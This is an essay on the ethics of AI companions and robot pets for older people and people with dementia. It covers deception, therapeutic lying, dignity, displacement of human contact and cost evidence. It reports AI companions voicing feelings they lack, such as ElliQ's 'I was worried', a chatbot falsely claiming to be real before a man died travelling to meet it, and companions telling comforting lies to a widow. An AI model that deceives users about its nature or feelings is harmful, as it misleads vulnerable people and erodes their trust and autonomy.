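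According to Saslow, ElliQ told Worrell "I was worried they'd deliver me to the wrong house!" within moments of being plugged in. It also said that it was thrilled to meet her and excited to start their journey together. The sentence about the house belongs at level 3, and in Danaher's scheme it is superficial state deception, if it is deception at all. ElliQ was claiming a feeling and implying that it had been awake and thinking about its destination on the way, when it had been in a box with no power. Even someone who accepts Danaher's argument about behaviour could not defend the claim, because an unpowered device shows no behaviour that could count as worry.

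The greeting is deceptive by Matthias's definition. Sorell and Draper would disagree, since it would not lead anyone to mistake a talking lamp for a person. For Sharkey and Sharkey, it depends on what the listener believes. Worrell had just asked whether the device was a robot and probably took the greeting as a pleasantry, but a new owner with dementia might believe it and feel sorry for the device.

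ElliQ can joke without claiming to feel anything. It told Worrell that it could talk the talk but not walk the walk, because "They forgot to build my legs." The joke reminds her that ElliQ is a machine, which the line about the wrong house encourages her to forget.

**"I missed you"** is also at level 3 and also suggests an inner state that the device lacks. It is harder to take as a joke, because people usually mean it when they say it to each other. If a companion has a record that its user was out from ten until four, it can truthfully say "You were out a long time." "I missed you" adds that her absence was painful, which gives her a reason to stay at home if she believes it. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. This one may serve those of a company that wants her to keep using its product.

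Some statements are neither clearly honest nor clearly deceptive. Dor Skuler of Intuition Robotics told investors that, besides asking how a user slept, ElliQ might say it "was thinking about" the stomach ache that kept them awake earlier in the week. The statement has some basis, because the software selects a stored memory before it speaks. But the user will probably imagine that ElliQ had been thinking about them in the meantime.

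What users say about their companions can be just as ambiguous. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) quotes Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow, who calls ElliQ "the closest thing to a human" she could have at home and says it makes her "feel cared for". The first remark shows that she knows it is not human. The second could accurately describe her own feelings, or it could mean that she thinks ElliQ cares. Sharkey and Sharkey would count it as deception only if she thinks ElliQ cares.

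All of this assumes that companions have no feelings. Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient, but they also say that a machine's claim to be a self is, at present, an explicit lie. A company can be at fault even if the question of sentience is unsettled. Danaher draws on an account in which reckless disregard for the truth can also be deceptive. A company shows such disregard if it has its product say "I missed you" without any reason to think that this is true.

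**A chatbot's claim to be human** combines two of Danaher's types, because it asserts an identity the chatbot lacks and hides that it is a program. If a company intends the claim and a user believes it, it is deception under all the definitions based on false belief. One man died travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real.

LLMs make it hard to defend the requirement that deception be intentional. A model trained on human writing may produce a reply about its childhood or its aching knees even though nobody wrote or wanted that line. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* recognises that humanlike expressions can emerge from training data as well as from deliberate design. If deception requires intention, a user who believes such a reply has not been deceived, even though his belief is just as false as if an engineer had planned it. Sharkey and Sharkey's definition handles this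 case better.

Developers who want humanlike conversation can still prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be human. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes how to train chatbots to write more like people, and recommends that they disclose that they are AI and avoid implying a human identity. Intuition Robotics has a similar policy for ElliQ. Under either rule, a companion that openly calls itself a robot could still say that it was worried.

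## Whether benign deception can be justified

A daughter may let her mother believe that a robot cat is alive because the belief makes her mother happy. This is benign deception, since she sustains a false belief for the good of the person who holds it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against such comforts in 2002, and *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) applies his argument to robots that look after older people.

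### The argument from delusion

The argument has four steps:

1. Robots cannot feel friendship, love or concern, so people who feel that a robot cares for them are deluded about what it is.
2. A good life requires seeing the world as it is.
3. Comfort that depends on a delusion is therefore no real benefit.
4. Supplying such comfort is wrong, even if the supplier means well.

Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons for valuing the truth. They think people have a duty to see the world accurately, although they call failing to do so only a minor moral fault. Their main reason is that people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. They cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give anyone the convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to trade their real life for it. Someone inside the machine also could not pursue what she wants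 in the real world, because she would not know what was happening there. Similarly, a lonely woman who believes her robot is a friend may stop looking for a human one.

The claim that it is wrong to comfort people by deceiving them draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must respect people as ends in themselves. On this view, someone who deceives an old woman, even to make her happy, treats her as an object to manipulate. Sparrow and Sparrow would not object to a robot that could really feel affection, but they think such a robot is highly unlikely.

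Many users are not deluded. Jan Worrell worried about her ElliQ during a power cut but still called it a robot. When van Maris and colleagues asked residents of retirement villages whether the robot Pepper was emotionally deceptive, 79% said no. This is weak evidence, because a resident who fully believed in Pepper's emotions would also say no. The other 21% are more informative, because they saw the displays of emotion as deceptive yet all scored medium or high on attachment to the robot. They were only about three of the 14 participants, but their responses suggest that people can become attached without being fooled.

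Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people can enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. They wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but ElliQ's long-standing users show that this is no longer true.

People with dementia, though, often do mistake robot pets for live ones, as the Swedish nursing-home staff reported. The argument from delusion therefore applies best to residents of a dementia ward and doesn't apply to many of the people who live alone with a talking device.

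**Pleasure counts in itself.** Nozick's machine suggests that people care about more than pleasant experiences, but it doesn't show that those experiences are worthless. Sparrow and Sparrow agree that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. Their objection therefore depends on the delusion being bad enough to outweigh the happiness. That is plausible for someone who gives up her whole life for an illusion, but much less so for a resident who spends an hour with a robot cat instead of staring at the wall.

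**Severe dementia may remove the duty to see the world accurately**, because nobody can have a duty that her illness prevents her from meeting. *Caring by Lying*, a philosophical defence of lying by family carers, notes that at some point communicating the truth may become impossible. But the people around her still have duties. Carter (2021), in *Grief, trauma and mistaken identity*, holds that respecting people with dementia as moral equals sometimes requires deceiving them. If so, Kant's principle doesn't settle whether deception is justified, because respect could require honesty in one case and a comforting lie in another.

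Sparrow and Sparrow could reply that a woman who always wanted real friends wanted something to be true of the world, and that this wish may still matter after she has forgotten it. But the wish is a reason to take away her robot cat only if the cat keeps real friends away.

### Judging a deception by its effects

Sharkey and Sharkey think a robot's deception is wrong if it is likely to harm individuals or society, whatever its makers intended, but they do not treat deception as wrong in itself. Sorell and Draper object only if the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for self-serving ends.

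Sharkey and Sharkey list several ways a robot could harm an older person. She might neglect her friends in favour of the robot, or become anxious about its welfare. She might tell it things she would not want others to know, or follow advice that does not suit her situation. Her family might also visit less if they think the robot meets her needs.

On this view, a robot cat can be acceptable for one resident and wrong for her neighbour. If the first strokes it and sleeps well while the second lies awake worrying because the cat won't eat, only the second has grounds for complaint. Staff would have to keep watching, since the first resident may start to worry later. Buyers also have little evidence about these harms, because trials have rarely measured them.

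The gap between this view and Sparrow's depends partly on what counts as harm. Suppose a man has always hated being fooled and now happily believes that his robot dog is alive. If going against his lifelong wish not to be fooled harms him, Sharkey and Sharkey would have to object almost as often as Sparrow does. If only his present feelings count, they could allow a great deal of deception.

*Robot Lies in Health Care* also holds that deception is permissible, and sometimes even the right thing to do, if it meets four criteria. Matthias derives these from an analysis of trust, autonomy and how deceptive behaviour erodes trust in communication. Concern for trust and autonomy can rule out lies that seem harmless. For example, a lie that persuades a woman to stay indoors may keep her calm, but it takes a decision away from her. If she discovers the lie, she may also doubt the device when it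 tells her to take a pill.

### Lying in dementia care

Carers faced these questions long before robot pets went on sale. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier work in which more than 90% of carers occasionally lied to the person they looked after. People often call this therapeutic lying when it is meant to spare that person distress. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* reports that many professionals admit to lying, even against their code of practice, because the truth can cause major distress, for example when a relative has died.

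*Care That Matters* describes a confused nursing home resident who had dressed up to leave and asked where her husband was. A care worker told her that he was at the cottage with her son, although her husband had died several years earlier. Staff in the study built such stories from details of the resident's life. Some said they felt forced to lie because the family had already hidden the truth.

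Carers have motives for lying besides kindness. Blum's four-year study of family carers, summarised in the taxonomy paper, concluded that deception was routine and served mainly as informal social control. In the nursing-home study, a worker mixed a resident's medicine into yogurt without telling her. Getting her to take it may well have been good for her, but it also made the worker's morning easier. A carer's belief that a lie is for the resident's good is therefore not enough to justify it.

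Dresser (2021), in *A Tangled Web*, accepts that benevolent deception can be justified, but thinks there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help. On this view, a carer would first try distraction, perhaps by suggesting a walk or asking about the person the resident is looking for. If that failed, the carer might go along with what the resident believes. The carer would lie outright only if the resident was still distressed and nothing else had worked.

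People with dementia have given similar answers. In interviews by Day and colleagues, cited by Dresser, they said deception could be justified if it prevented distress or brought some other benefit, but warned that lying could reduce their autonomy. For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, yet they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. A white lie is deliberate too, so they were probably judging the motive. People who can take part in a focus group usually have milder memory problems, and they may feel differently later in the illness.

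### A widow asks when her husband will be home

Suppose a widow with dementia asks her talking companion when her husband will be home. He died five years ago. The companion could respond in at least four ways:

| Response | Example | What she then believes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "I'm sorry, he died five years ago." | the truth, until she forgets it | She grieves afresh each time she asks |
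| Redirection | "How did the two of you meet?" | what she believed before | She notices that she got no answer |
| Agreement | "He should be back soon." | he is alive and on his way | She waits up for him |
| Invented message | "He rang to say he'll be home at six." | he is alive and has just phoned | She acts on it, and may later distrust real messages |

Sparrow and Sparrow would reject both the agreement and the invented message, because they hold that intending to deceive people is unethical even when the deception benefits them. They might also have doubts about redirection, because it leaves a false belief in place and they think it is bad to prolong a deception.

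Sharkey and Sharkey would judge each reply by its effects. Correcting her is a poor choice if she weeps for an hour and has forgotten the reason by morning. Agreeing with her might do no harm at bedtime, but at four in the afternoon it could leave her standing at the front door until dark. Sorell and Draper would object to a reply only if the company had chosen it for its own ends, such as keeping her talking.

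The strongest objection to the invented message is that it could damage trust, a central concern of *Robot Lies in Health Care*. Devices such as ElliQ place real calls to relatives. If one makes up a call from a woman's husband, she has no reason to believe it when it says her daughter phoned. The message could also reduce her autonomy, because she might cancel an outing to be home at six.

On Dresser's view, the companion should redirect her first, agree with her only if she remains distressed, and invent a message last, if at all. Redirection is also the reply easiest to reconcile with the other positions. But she may ask again, and the companion could then call her daughter or a care worker, who can judge whether she needs the truth, a distraction or a lie.

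Redirection is also hard when the user wants something done. In *The friend she needs to call*, Tober (2026) describes Margaret, a care-home resident who says every morning that she must ring Tommy, a childhood friend who died 20 years ago. Tober, who studies voice companions in Ottawa care homes, suggests that a companion could ask Margaret about the treehouse she and Tommy shared, but leaves open how it should respond when she asks to call him. A companion that can place calls would have to refuse, and Margaret would probably want to know why.

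### When the speaker is a machine

*Caring by Lying* defends lies within informal caregiving relationships. After fifty years of marriage, a husband knows which stories comfort his wife and which frighten her. A company that writes one reply for all its customers has no such relationship with them, so the defence does not cover its product.

A company's decision also affects far more people. The care worker who mentioned the cottage was choosing for one woman on one day. If 10,000 widows ask a companion the same question and a lie suits 95% of them, the other 500 get the wrong answer. The care worker would probably notice if her story made things worse and could change it, but a companion in a private flat may repeat the mistake every evening with nobody there to stop it.

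Tober points out that a speaker still cannot take in the situation in a room. A companion on the telephone can hear that a woman's voice is shaking, but it cannot see that she has put on her coat. Care workers can agree at the start of a shift on what to tell her, but a companion may not know what others have said. If her daughter told her yesterday that her husband had died and the companion now says he is at work, she has to work out which of them is lying.

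On the other hand, lying is harder to excuse in a machine. The worker who helps Margaret with breakfast has eleven other residents to see before lunch, and a quick lie saves time. An AI companion can instead ask about the treehouse every morning without becoming impatient.

An LLM companion may not apply the same rule each time. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three language models whether it was morally correct to tell a dying mother with dementia that her late husband was at the grocery store. They put the question to each model in three wordings that stressed duties and three that stressed consequences. When the wording stressed duties, seven of the nine possible pairs of answers from the same model conflicted, compared with one of nine when it stressed consequences.

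The result needs some caution because Nokhiz and colleagues used a strict test, which counted one pair of answers as conflicting even though both were sympathetic to the lie. The models were also small, with at most 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far weaker than the best current ones. They were asked to judge someone else's lie, not to answer the mother themselves. Still, a user with dementia may word the same question differently every day, and LLMs tend to go along with what users seem to believe. A company that wants consistent answers should decide in advance how its companion handles questions about the dead, and test it with many wordings.

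### What older people say they want

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 825 American adults to a June 2020 online survey. Respondents, who were 64 years old on average, saw pictures of two talking robots, one of them ElliQ. They were then asked how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main support person letting them believe that an artificial companion was a real human.

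| Answer | Aged 65 and over | Under 65 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 48.9% | 35.7% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 24.1% | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 20.2% | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 6.9% | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Overall, 69.3% were uncomfortable, including 73% of those aged 65 and over. Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than others. Those who reported memory problems, or whose parents had had dementia, did not clearly differ from the rest. Most respondents (68.7%) also doubted that a talking companion would make them less lonely, so they may have seen little benefit to weigh against the deception.

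About 95% of the respondents were white, and most had a college degree. None was known to be living with dementia. The question was also about a companion that passes for a human, and a person could reject that but still be happy with a robot cat or a kind lie about a dead husband.

People seem to judge some robot lies more harshly than others. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate several kinds of deception, including a robot telling a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. According to Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?*, people tended to accept lies that spared someone pain but disapproved of robots that misrepresented their own abilities. If older users agree, a companion that pretends to be human is harder to defend than one that tells the widow a comforting lie. But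 people who approve of a single lie in a short story may not have considered a device repeating it every evening.

A study in Singapore also gives makers a reason not to disguise their products. A university team there asked 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, an LLM chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a friendly Singaporean woman, and then asked whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that people were more willing to use one if the chatbot seemed genuine and the conversation felt close. Among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more humanlike were less willing.

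This finding counts against the idea that people will welcome a companion only if it passes for human, but it does not prove that a less humanlike chatbot would attract more users. The researchers did not vary how humanlike Ami Chat was, and making it seem more like a machine might also make conversations feel less close. Participants had only one session, and Asia Research News notes that intending to use a chatbot does not prove lasting use.

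Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll as a better way to consult older people. A representative sample would question robotics researchers and their critics at length before voting. The organisers would ask participants to compare a robot with realistic alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours, rather than with nothing. Sparrow and Sparrow expect older people to reject most uses of robots in their care. The American survey also suggests opposition to deception, but its respondents answered a single question without first hearing from researchers or critics.

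### Consent before dementia progresses

People could decide whether to accept deception while they still understand the question. A woman in the early stages of dementia might say that she would rather hear a kind lie than grieve every night. Carers who later tell her such a lie are following her wishes, so it is much harder to accuse them of treating her as an object. Advance consent also suits a group as divided as the American respondents, nearly a third of whom were comfortable believing that a companion was human.

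Consent to deception would have to be specific, and a general agreement to "companion technology" would not cover it. A woman might be happy to mistake a robot cat for a live one, but not a recorded voice for her son's. She might not want a machine to tell her falsely that her husband is at work, even if she would let her daughter do so.

People may also find it hard to predict what they will want. Some who commented on the survey by Berridge and colleagues said their answer would depend on how severe their dementia was and whether they could still talk. Another 16 thought that by then they would have no opinion or would not care. Dresser has argued elsewhere that advance directives made specifically for dementia have limited value. Consent is probably more reliable if carers ask again as the illness progresses, and the Irish focus groups suggest they can do this for some time.

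Another problem with advance consent to deception is that a person who has forgotten that her cat is a machine cannot withdraw her consent. Somebody else has to withdraw it if she starts leaving out food or lying awake. If nobody asked her while she could still consent, the survey results support honesty about what the companion is, since most respondents did not want anyone to let them believe it was human.

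The hardest case is an earlier refusal to be deceived that no longer suits the person who made it. Suppose a man wrote that no machine should ever fool him, and five years later he sleeps well only with a robot cat on his bed. Taking the cat away would honour a wish he has forgotten, but he would sleep badly. His carers could let him keep the cat, never tell him that it is alive, and answer honestly if he asks.

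## Dignity and the loss of human contact

Some people object to robot pets even when nobody is deceived. A son who finds his father, a retired judge, stroking a robot seal may feel that the care home has taken away his father's dignity, though his father may know the seal is a robot and still enjoy it.

Whether the son is right depends on what he means by dignity. In 2003, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin proposed dropping the word because people use it so loosely. *Robots and Human Dignity*, a paper on robots in the care of older people, instead distinguishes the word's different meanings.

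In one sense, dignity is a worth that all human beings have and cannot lose. A prisoner in a concentration camp keeps it, and so does a woman with advanced dementia. It explains why her treatment matters as much as anyone else's. But because no robot can take it away, it doesn't help anyone decide which robots to buy.

Dignity can also mean that other people treat someone as an adult with a history and opinions. Human carers do not always manage this. In 2012 the BBC showed hidden-camera footage of staff washing Maria Worroll, a care-home resident with Alzheimer's disease, without speaking to her.

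The philosopher Martha Nussbaum ties dignity to what people are able to do and to be. Her list of ten central capabilities includes good health, moving about freely, forming attachments, spending time with others and playing. A life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum of each. A capability is an opportunity that people are free to decline. Someone who is fasting, for example, could choose to eat, while someone who is starving could not.

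The same practice can offend dignity in one way and serve it in another:

| Practice | How it may offend | How it may serve |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a woman a robot seal | Visitors think the home treats her like a child | She plays, and neighbours stop to talk |
| Lifting a man with a robot | It carries him like a baby | He can join the others at dinner |
| Washing him by machine | He loses a conversation with a carer | No stranger sees him naked |
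| Using a robot to keep a woman with dementia indoors at night | She cannot go where she likes | She can go on living at home |

Privacy from strangers matters to many people who need care. *Robots and Human Dignity* mentions a man with dementia who had 106 different carers in the year before he died. His wife said this violated his right to dignity.

### Treating adults like children

The complaint about toys had already come up when carers gave dolls to people with dementia. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, cite studies in which some carers, relatives and fellow residents found this demeaning. They suspect that PARO has less of this problem, because adults tend to be interested in robots and nobody who is old today had a robot seal as a child, but they had no data on how onlookers see PARO.

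The Hyodol doll looks more like a child's toy than PARO does, but it plays the role of a grandchild, so its user is still the adult. A device that praised an older woman for finishing her soup would be more patronising, even if it looked nothing like a toy.

One reply is that adults may play if they want to. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes play, with no age limit. Amanda Sharkey watched a man with dementia enjoy PARO, the robot seal. He talked about pets he had owned and told it, "Whoever made you was very clever." Taking the seal away because it looks childish would have put other people's embarrassment above his pleasure.

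Enjoying a robot doesn't prove that it suits a resident, though, because people learn to like what they can get. If a home offers nothing all afternoon except a robot seal, a resident may play with it and still feel humiliated. If the home also has a choir, newspapers and somebody to argue with about the news, and she still picks the seal, that is much better evidence that it suits her.

Onlookers' opinions matter if they affect how staff behave. Sharkey and Wood worry that poorly trained care workers might make fun of someone playing with PARO. A home should train its staff to prevent this, since the resident has done nothing wrong.

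### The company that comes with care

Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that robots will reduce the human contact older people have. Often the only people a frail person sees regularly are those who wash, dress and feed her or clean her room. If a machine cleaned her room, it might do the job just as well, but she would lose a conversation she looks forward to.

An older woman whose cleaner is replaced by a robot would also lose some recognition from other people. When she asks the cleaner to leave her armchair by the window and the cleaner does so, another person has taken her wishes seriously. A robot could put the chair in the same place, but Sparrow and Sparrow doubt that this would give her the same sense of control over her life.

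They do not object to a machine that helps carers lift bedridden residents, as long as staff hours stay the same. But they expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended, because wages are a care home's largest cost.

The argument applies less directly to AI companions than to cleaning robots. A robot seal can't take over a carer's practical work, such as washing and feeding. It could still reduce human contact if a manager decides that a resident with a seal on her lap doesn't need a visit. At home, a daughter may ring less often once a device reminds her mother to take her pills.

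*Robots and Human Dignity* uses Nussbaum's list to reach a more favourable view of companions. A companion can give an isolated woman something to be attached to, a reason to laugh and a subject to talk about with other people. If society owes everyone a minimum of these things, it may have a duty to offer her a companion when no person is available.

Often no person is available to keep an isolated older adult company. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (Galvez Trigo and Willis, 2026) describes a pilot of AI companions with the charity Age UK South Gloucestershire. The pilot's organisers want the companions to supplement the waiting list for volunteer befrienders, and volunteers help people learn to use the app. Without the app, someone on that list may have nobody to talk to.

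But Nussbaum's minimum applies to each capability separately, so extra play cannot make up for too little human company. If a resident loses the few visits she had because she has an AI companion, she is worse off by this standard, however much she enjoys the companion. *Robots and Human Dignity* suggests that some trade-offs may be unavoidable late in life. It also notes that Nussbaum compiled her list without considering machines, which leaves open whether talking to a program counts as social interaction.

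The lack of visitors also results partly from how much society spends on human company. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots in aged care*, accepts a case for robots when the people receiving care have chosen them, but warns that stressing the possibility of that choice could be self-fulfilling. For example, a council that expects people to choose robots may recruit fewer befrienders, leaving the robot as the only choice.

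### Evidence on whether companions displace people

To measure displacement, researchers would count visits, phone calls and minutes of staff time before and after a companion arrives. They would need a control group, because visits can also fall when a daughter changes jobs or a resident stops recognising her family. They would also need to count for months, since families are unlikely to change their habits in the first few weeks. Nobody appears to have done all of this, but several studies have measured part of it.

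Murayama and Takase found no clear change in social contacts, but their Tokyo trial was far too small to rule out a change. If contacts vary as much elsewhere, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of four contacts a month.

In care homes, PARO seems to encourage conversation. Sharkey and Wood describe a study by Kidd, Taggart and Turkle of 23 residents in two nursing homes. The researchers concluded that the working seal increased social interaction compared with a switched-off seal or no seal. In the New Zealand trial by Robinson and colleagues, residents talked to each other more when PARO was present than when the home's own dog was. These results count against the idea that a robot pet makes people withdraw, but they don't show whether relatives visit less often. Sharkey and Wood also say it is unclear what PARO does for someone left alone with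 it.

The best evidence on staffing comes from Japan. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Homes that buy robots may also be better managed, so the researchers used regional differences in subsidies rather than simply comparing homes with and without robots. Homes were more likely to have a robot where the regional government planned to subsidise more robots. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, the staffing differences associated with the subsidies can be attributed to the robots.

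Contrary to what Sparrow and Sparrow predicted, robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and fewer problems keeping staff, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from APARC, the Stanford research centre.

This is encouraging, but it is only limited evidence about companions. Only 2.8% of the homes, or about 24, had robots for communication. Robots that monitor residents, for example by detecting falls, were much more common. All the growth in staff was among people on flexible, often part-time contracts. The survey did not record hours, so residents may have had no more time with staff than before. All the homes were also non-profit, as Japanese law requires, while Sparrow and Sparrow worried about an increasingly commercial sector.

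Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, come closer to measuring how staff spend their time. They surveyed Japanese homes several times and recorded which tasks robots performed. As robots took over some of the work, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used restraints less, and fewer residents had pressure sores. Sparrow and Sparrow would accept the use of robots in a home that keeps its staff and gives them more time for residents.

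There is less evidence about people living in their own homes. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China, 39% of whom used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and other differences, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users on the three-item UCLA loneliness scale. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively weak ties to family and friends and 0.7 points among those with relatively strong ties.

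That pattern would make sense if AI fills a gap in people's social lives. But Chen and colleagues surveyed each person only once. A widower whose children stopped calling after he got the app would look the same in the data as one whose children had never called. Users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were also lonelier, but the survey cannot show which came first.

### Friendship with a machine

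Even if an AI companion doesn't take anyone's place, it may seem poor company because it doesn't care about its user. Galvez Trigo and Willis say no machine can supply a relationship in which both people choose to be there.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree that software cannot care about anyone, but their main argument is that a user cannot be a friend to an AI companion unless she misunderstands what it is. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome this, and share part of their lives. Caring about something in that way requires believing that it has a good of its own, meaning needs and interests that don't depend on anyone else's purposes. People and animals have such a good, they argue, but an AI companion does not.

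Jan Worrell worried about her ElliQ during the power cut. Restoring the power was good for Worrell, who got her companion back, but it's hard to say whether it did ElliQ any good. A dog shut in a cold shed suffers even if its owner doesn't mind.

Several philosophers and roboticists defend one-sided ties to robots. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets and points out that people can care for something that does not care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes "e-friendship", a fondness and commitment that runs only from the person to the robot. Lott and Hasselberger can accept that affection is sometimes one-sided. Darling's comparison does not answer their argument, because a pet, unlike a robot, has a good of its own to care about. Jecker's account has a similar problem if commitment includes wanting to protect the robot from harm, because it is unclear what could harm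 something that has no interests.

But a relationship can be worth having without being a friendship. According to Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar argues that a relationship with the chatbot Replika is not comparable to one between people, but that the lack of mutual feeling does not rule out every emotional relationship with AI. People cry over characters in novels and talk to photographs of dead husbands. Even Lott and Hasselberger accept that we might reasonably treat AI agents as something like fictional characters.

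*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* illustrates this more modest value. Five Japanese women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, lived with a small talking robot called RoBoHoN for 18 months. Psychological scales showed no consistent improvement, but the women said they enjoyed the conversations, and four of the five wanted to keep using the robot. Their enjoyment is a good reason to let them have it, but not to call it a treatment.

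Lott and Hasselberger go further, arguing that the idea of a tool for loneliness is misguided and that such tools may weaken people's ability to form friendships. The first claim seems too strong, since a tool can make a lonely evening easier without being a friend. The second is an empirical question that their argument about the nature of friendship can't settle.

Sparrow and Sparrow identify a related problem for designers. Friends and pets are interesting partly because they make demands, often inconvenient ones. Some robot pets imitate this by sulking when their owners neglect them. But makers also advertise robots as less trouble than animals, and a companion that its owner can switch off cannot demand much.

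### Conditions of acceptance in London and Osaka

Older people who have tried an LLM companion share some of these concerns. For *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (2026), Satake and colleagues let 17 older people in London try a robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment used one at home for a week and then gave interviews. Participants thought it could help lonely older people, but on several conditions:

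- It should reply promptly and take turns properly in conversation.
- Users should be able to control it.
- Its makers should protect users' privacy and handle their data responsibly.
- People who need it should have access to it.
- It should not replace human contact.

In a small, brief study by Satake and colleagues, participants felt some social presence from a robot but found its conversation limited in depth and in how well it suited them. The study tested whether people would accept the robot, not whether it made them less lonely. The researchers conclude that such robots may offer acceptable "low-intensity support" to some older people, and call for longer trials.

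A manufacturer can shorten delays and add an off switch, but it cannot promise that relatives will keep visiting or that a council will keep paying for carers. Families and the organisations that provide AI companions would have to ensure that human contact continues. Age UK South Gloucestershire, for instance, could keep people on the waiting list after they get the app and count how many later receive a human befriender.

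## Cost savings as a justification

Officials who buy companions often make two claims for them. Greg Olsen, head of New York's Office for the Aging, has said that the talking robot ElliQ makes people less lonely and, according to WAMC, that it is cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people. Together these claims form the double-benefit argument, which holds that companions improve users' lives and also save scarce care resources. Haltaufderheide, Lucht and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, set it out in three steps:

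1. **Care will be scarce.** More people will need care, and for longer, while fewer people will be available to provide it or pay for it.
2. **Companions save resources.** They take over routine tasks, so the same staff and money can meet more needs.
3. **Users lose nothing.** Companions maintain or even improve their well-being and their control over their own lives.

Population and workforce figures support the claim that carers are scarce, but governments can influence how many there are. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) puts the median wage of American direct care workers at $15.43 an hour and cites low pay as one reason so many leave. Better pay would probably keep more of them.

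To show that a companion saves resources, researchers have to add up its price, the staff time it takes and any later care, then compare the total with the cost of a realistic alternative. They also need to compare users' well-being with the same alternative to show that users lose nothing. Both results have to come from the same way of using the companion. A care home can't claim the benefits of nurse-led sessions with a robot seal if it calculates the savings from residents using the seal without staff.

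### What the comparative studies found

Haltaufderheide and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2021 that compared a care robot or similar device with an alternative, or compared users before and after using one. They found 39 reports with 1,791 participants. Some evidence supported a benefit from PARO for mood, agitation and quality of life. PARO seemed to work better in staff-led sessions and for people with milder symptoms.

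There was much less evidence of savings. Only one report examined PARO's cost-effectiveness, and none showed that care workers had fewer tasks or spent the time they saved on other care. Haltaufderheide and colleagues suspect that the work instead changes to include supervising the device. The later Japanese trial by Inoue and colleagues found that staff felt less burdened when PARO came out more often, but it did not show that they worked fewer hours.

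The review includes a more favourable result from a trial of 60 people recovering at home after a hospital stay for chronic lung disease. A robot called iRobi helped patients keep to their treatment and produced a net cost benefit. However, the trial was so small that a few hospital stays could decide the result. Any saving may also have come from the treatment reminders, in which case it is weak evidence that companionship saves money.

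Researchers often assume the savings they would need to demonstrate. Ten of the 39 reports refer to all three steps of the double-benefit argument. *Post COVID-19 Smart Device Specifications in U.S. Medicaid Section 1915(c) Waiver Coverage*, a conference poster with contributors from ElliQ's maker, states that smart devices can ease shortages of carers. But the study behind it examined which devices Medicaid programmes cover, so it did not test that claim.

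### The price of a calmer resident

The one cost-effectiveness study of PARO used data from the Queensland trial, which compared the working seal with a switched-off one and with usual care. Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *The cost-effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal, to reduce agitation*, calculated an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of each extra unit of benefit:

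ratio = (cost with PARO − cost of usual care) ÷ (points of agitation averted compared with usual care)

The working seal cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal cost $37.26 more. Each point of agitation averted on the Cohen-Mansfield short form cost $13.01 with the working seal and $12.85 with the switched-off one. Dividing the costs by these ratios gives the size of the benefit that Mervin and colleagues assumed:

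working seal: 50.47 ÷ 13.01 ≈ 3.9 points

switched-off seal: 37.26 ÷ 12.85 ≈ 2.9 points

However, the single figure of $13.01 per point omits the uncertainty in the trial's result. Agitation did not differ significantly between the groups, and the interval ran from 5.8 points better with the working seal to 2.0 points worse. If the true benefit is 5.8 points, each point costs $8.70. If it is half a point, each point costs about $101. If it is zero, the ratio has no meaning, and if the true effect is at the unfavourable end of the interval, the home spends $50.47 per resident and increases agitation.

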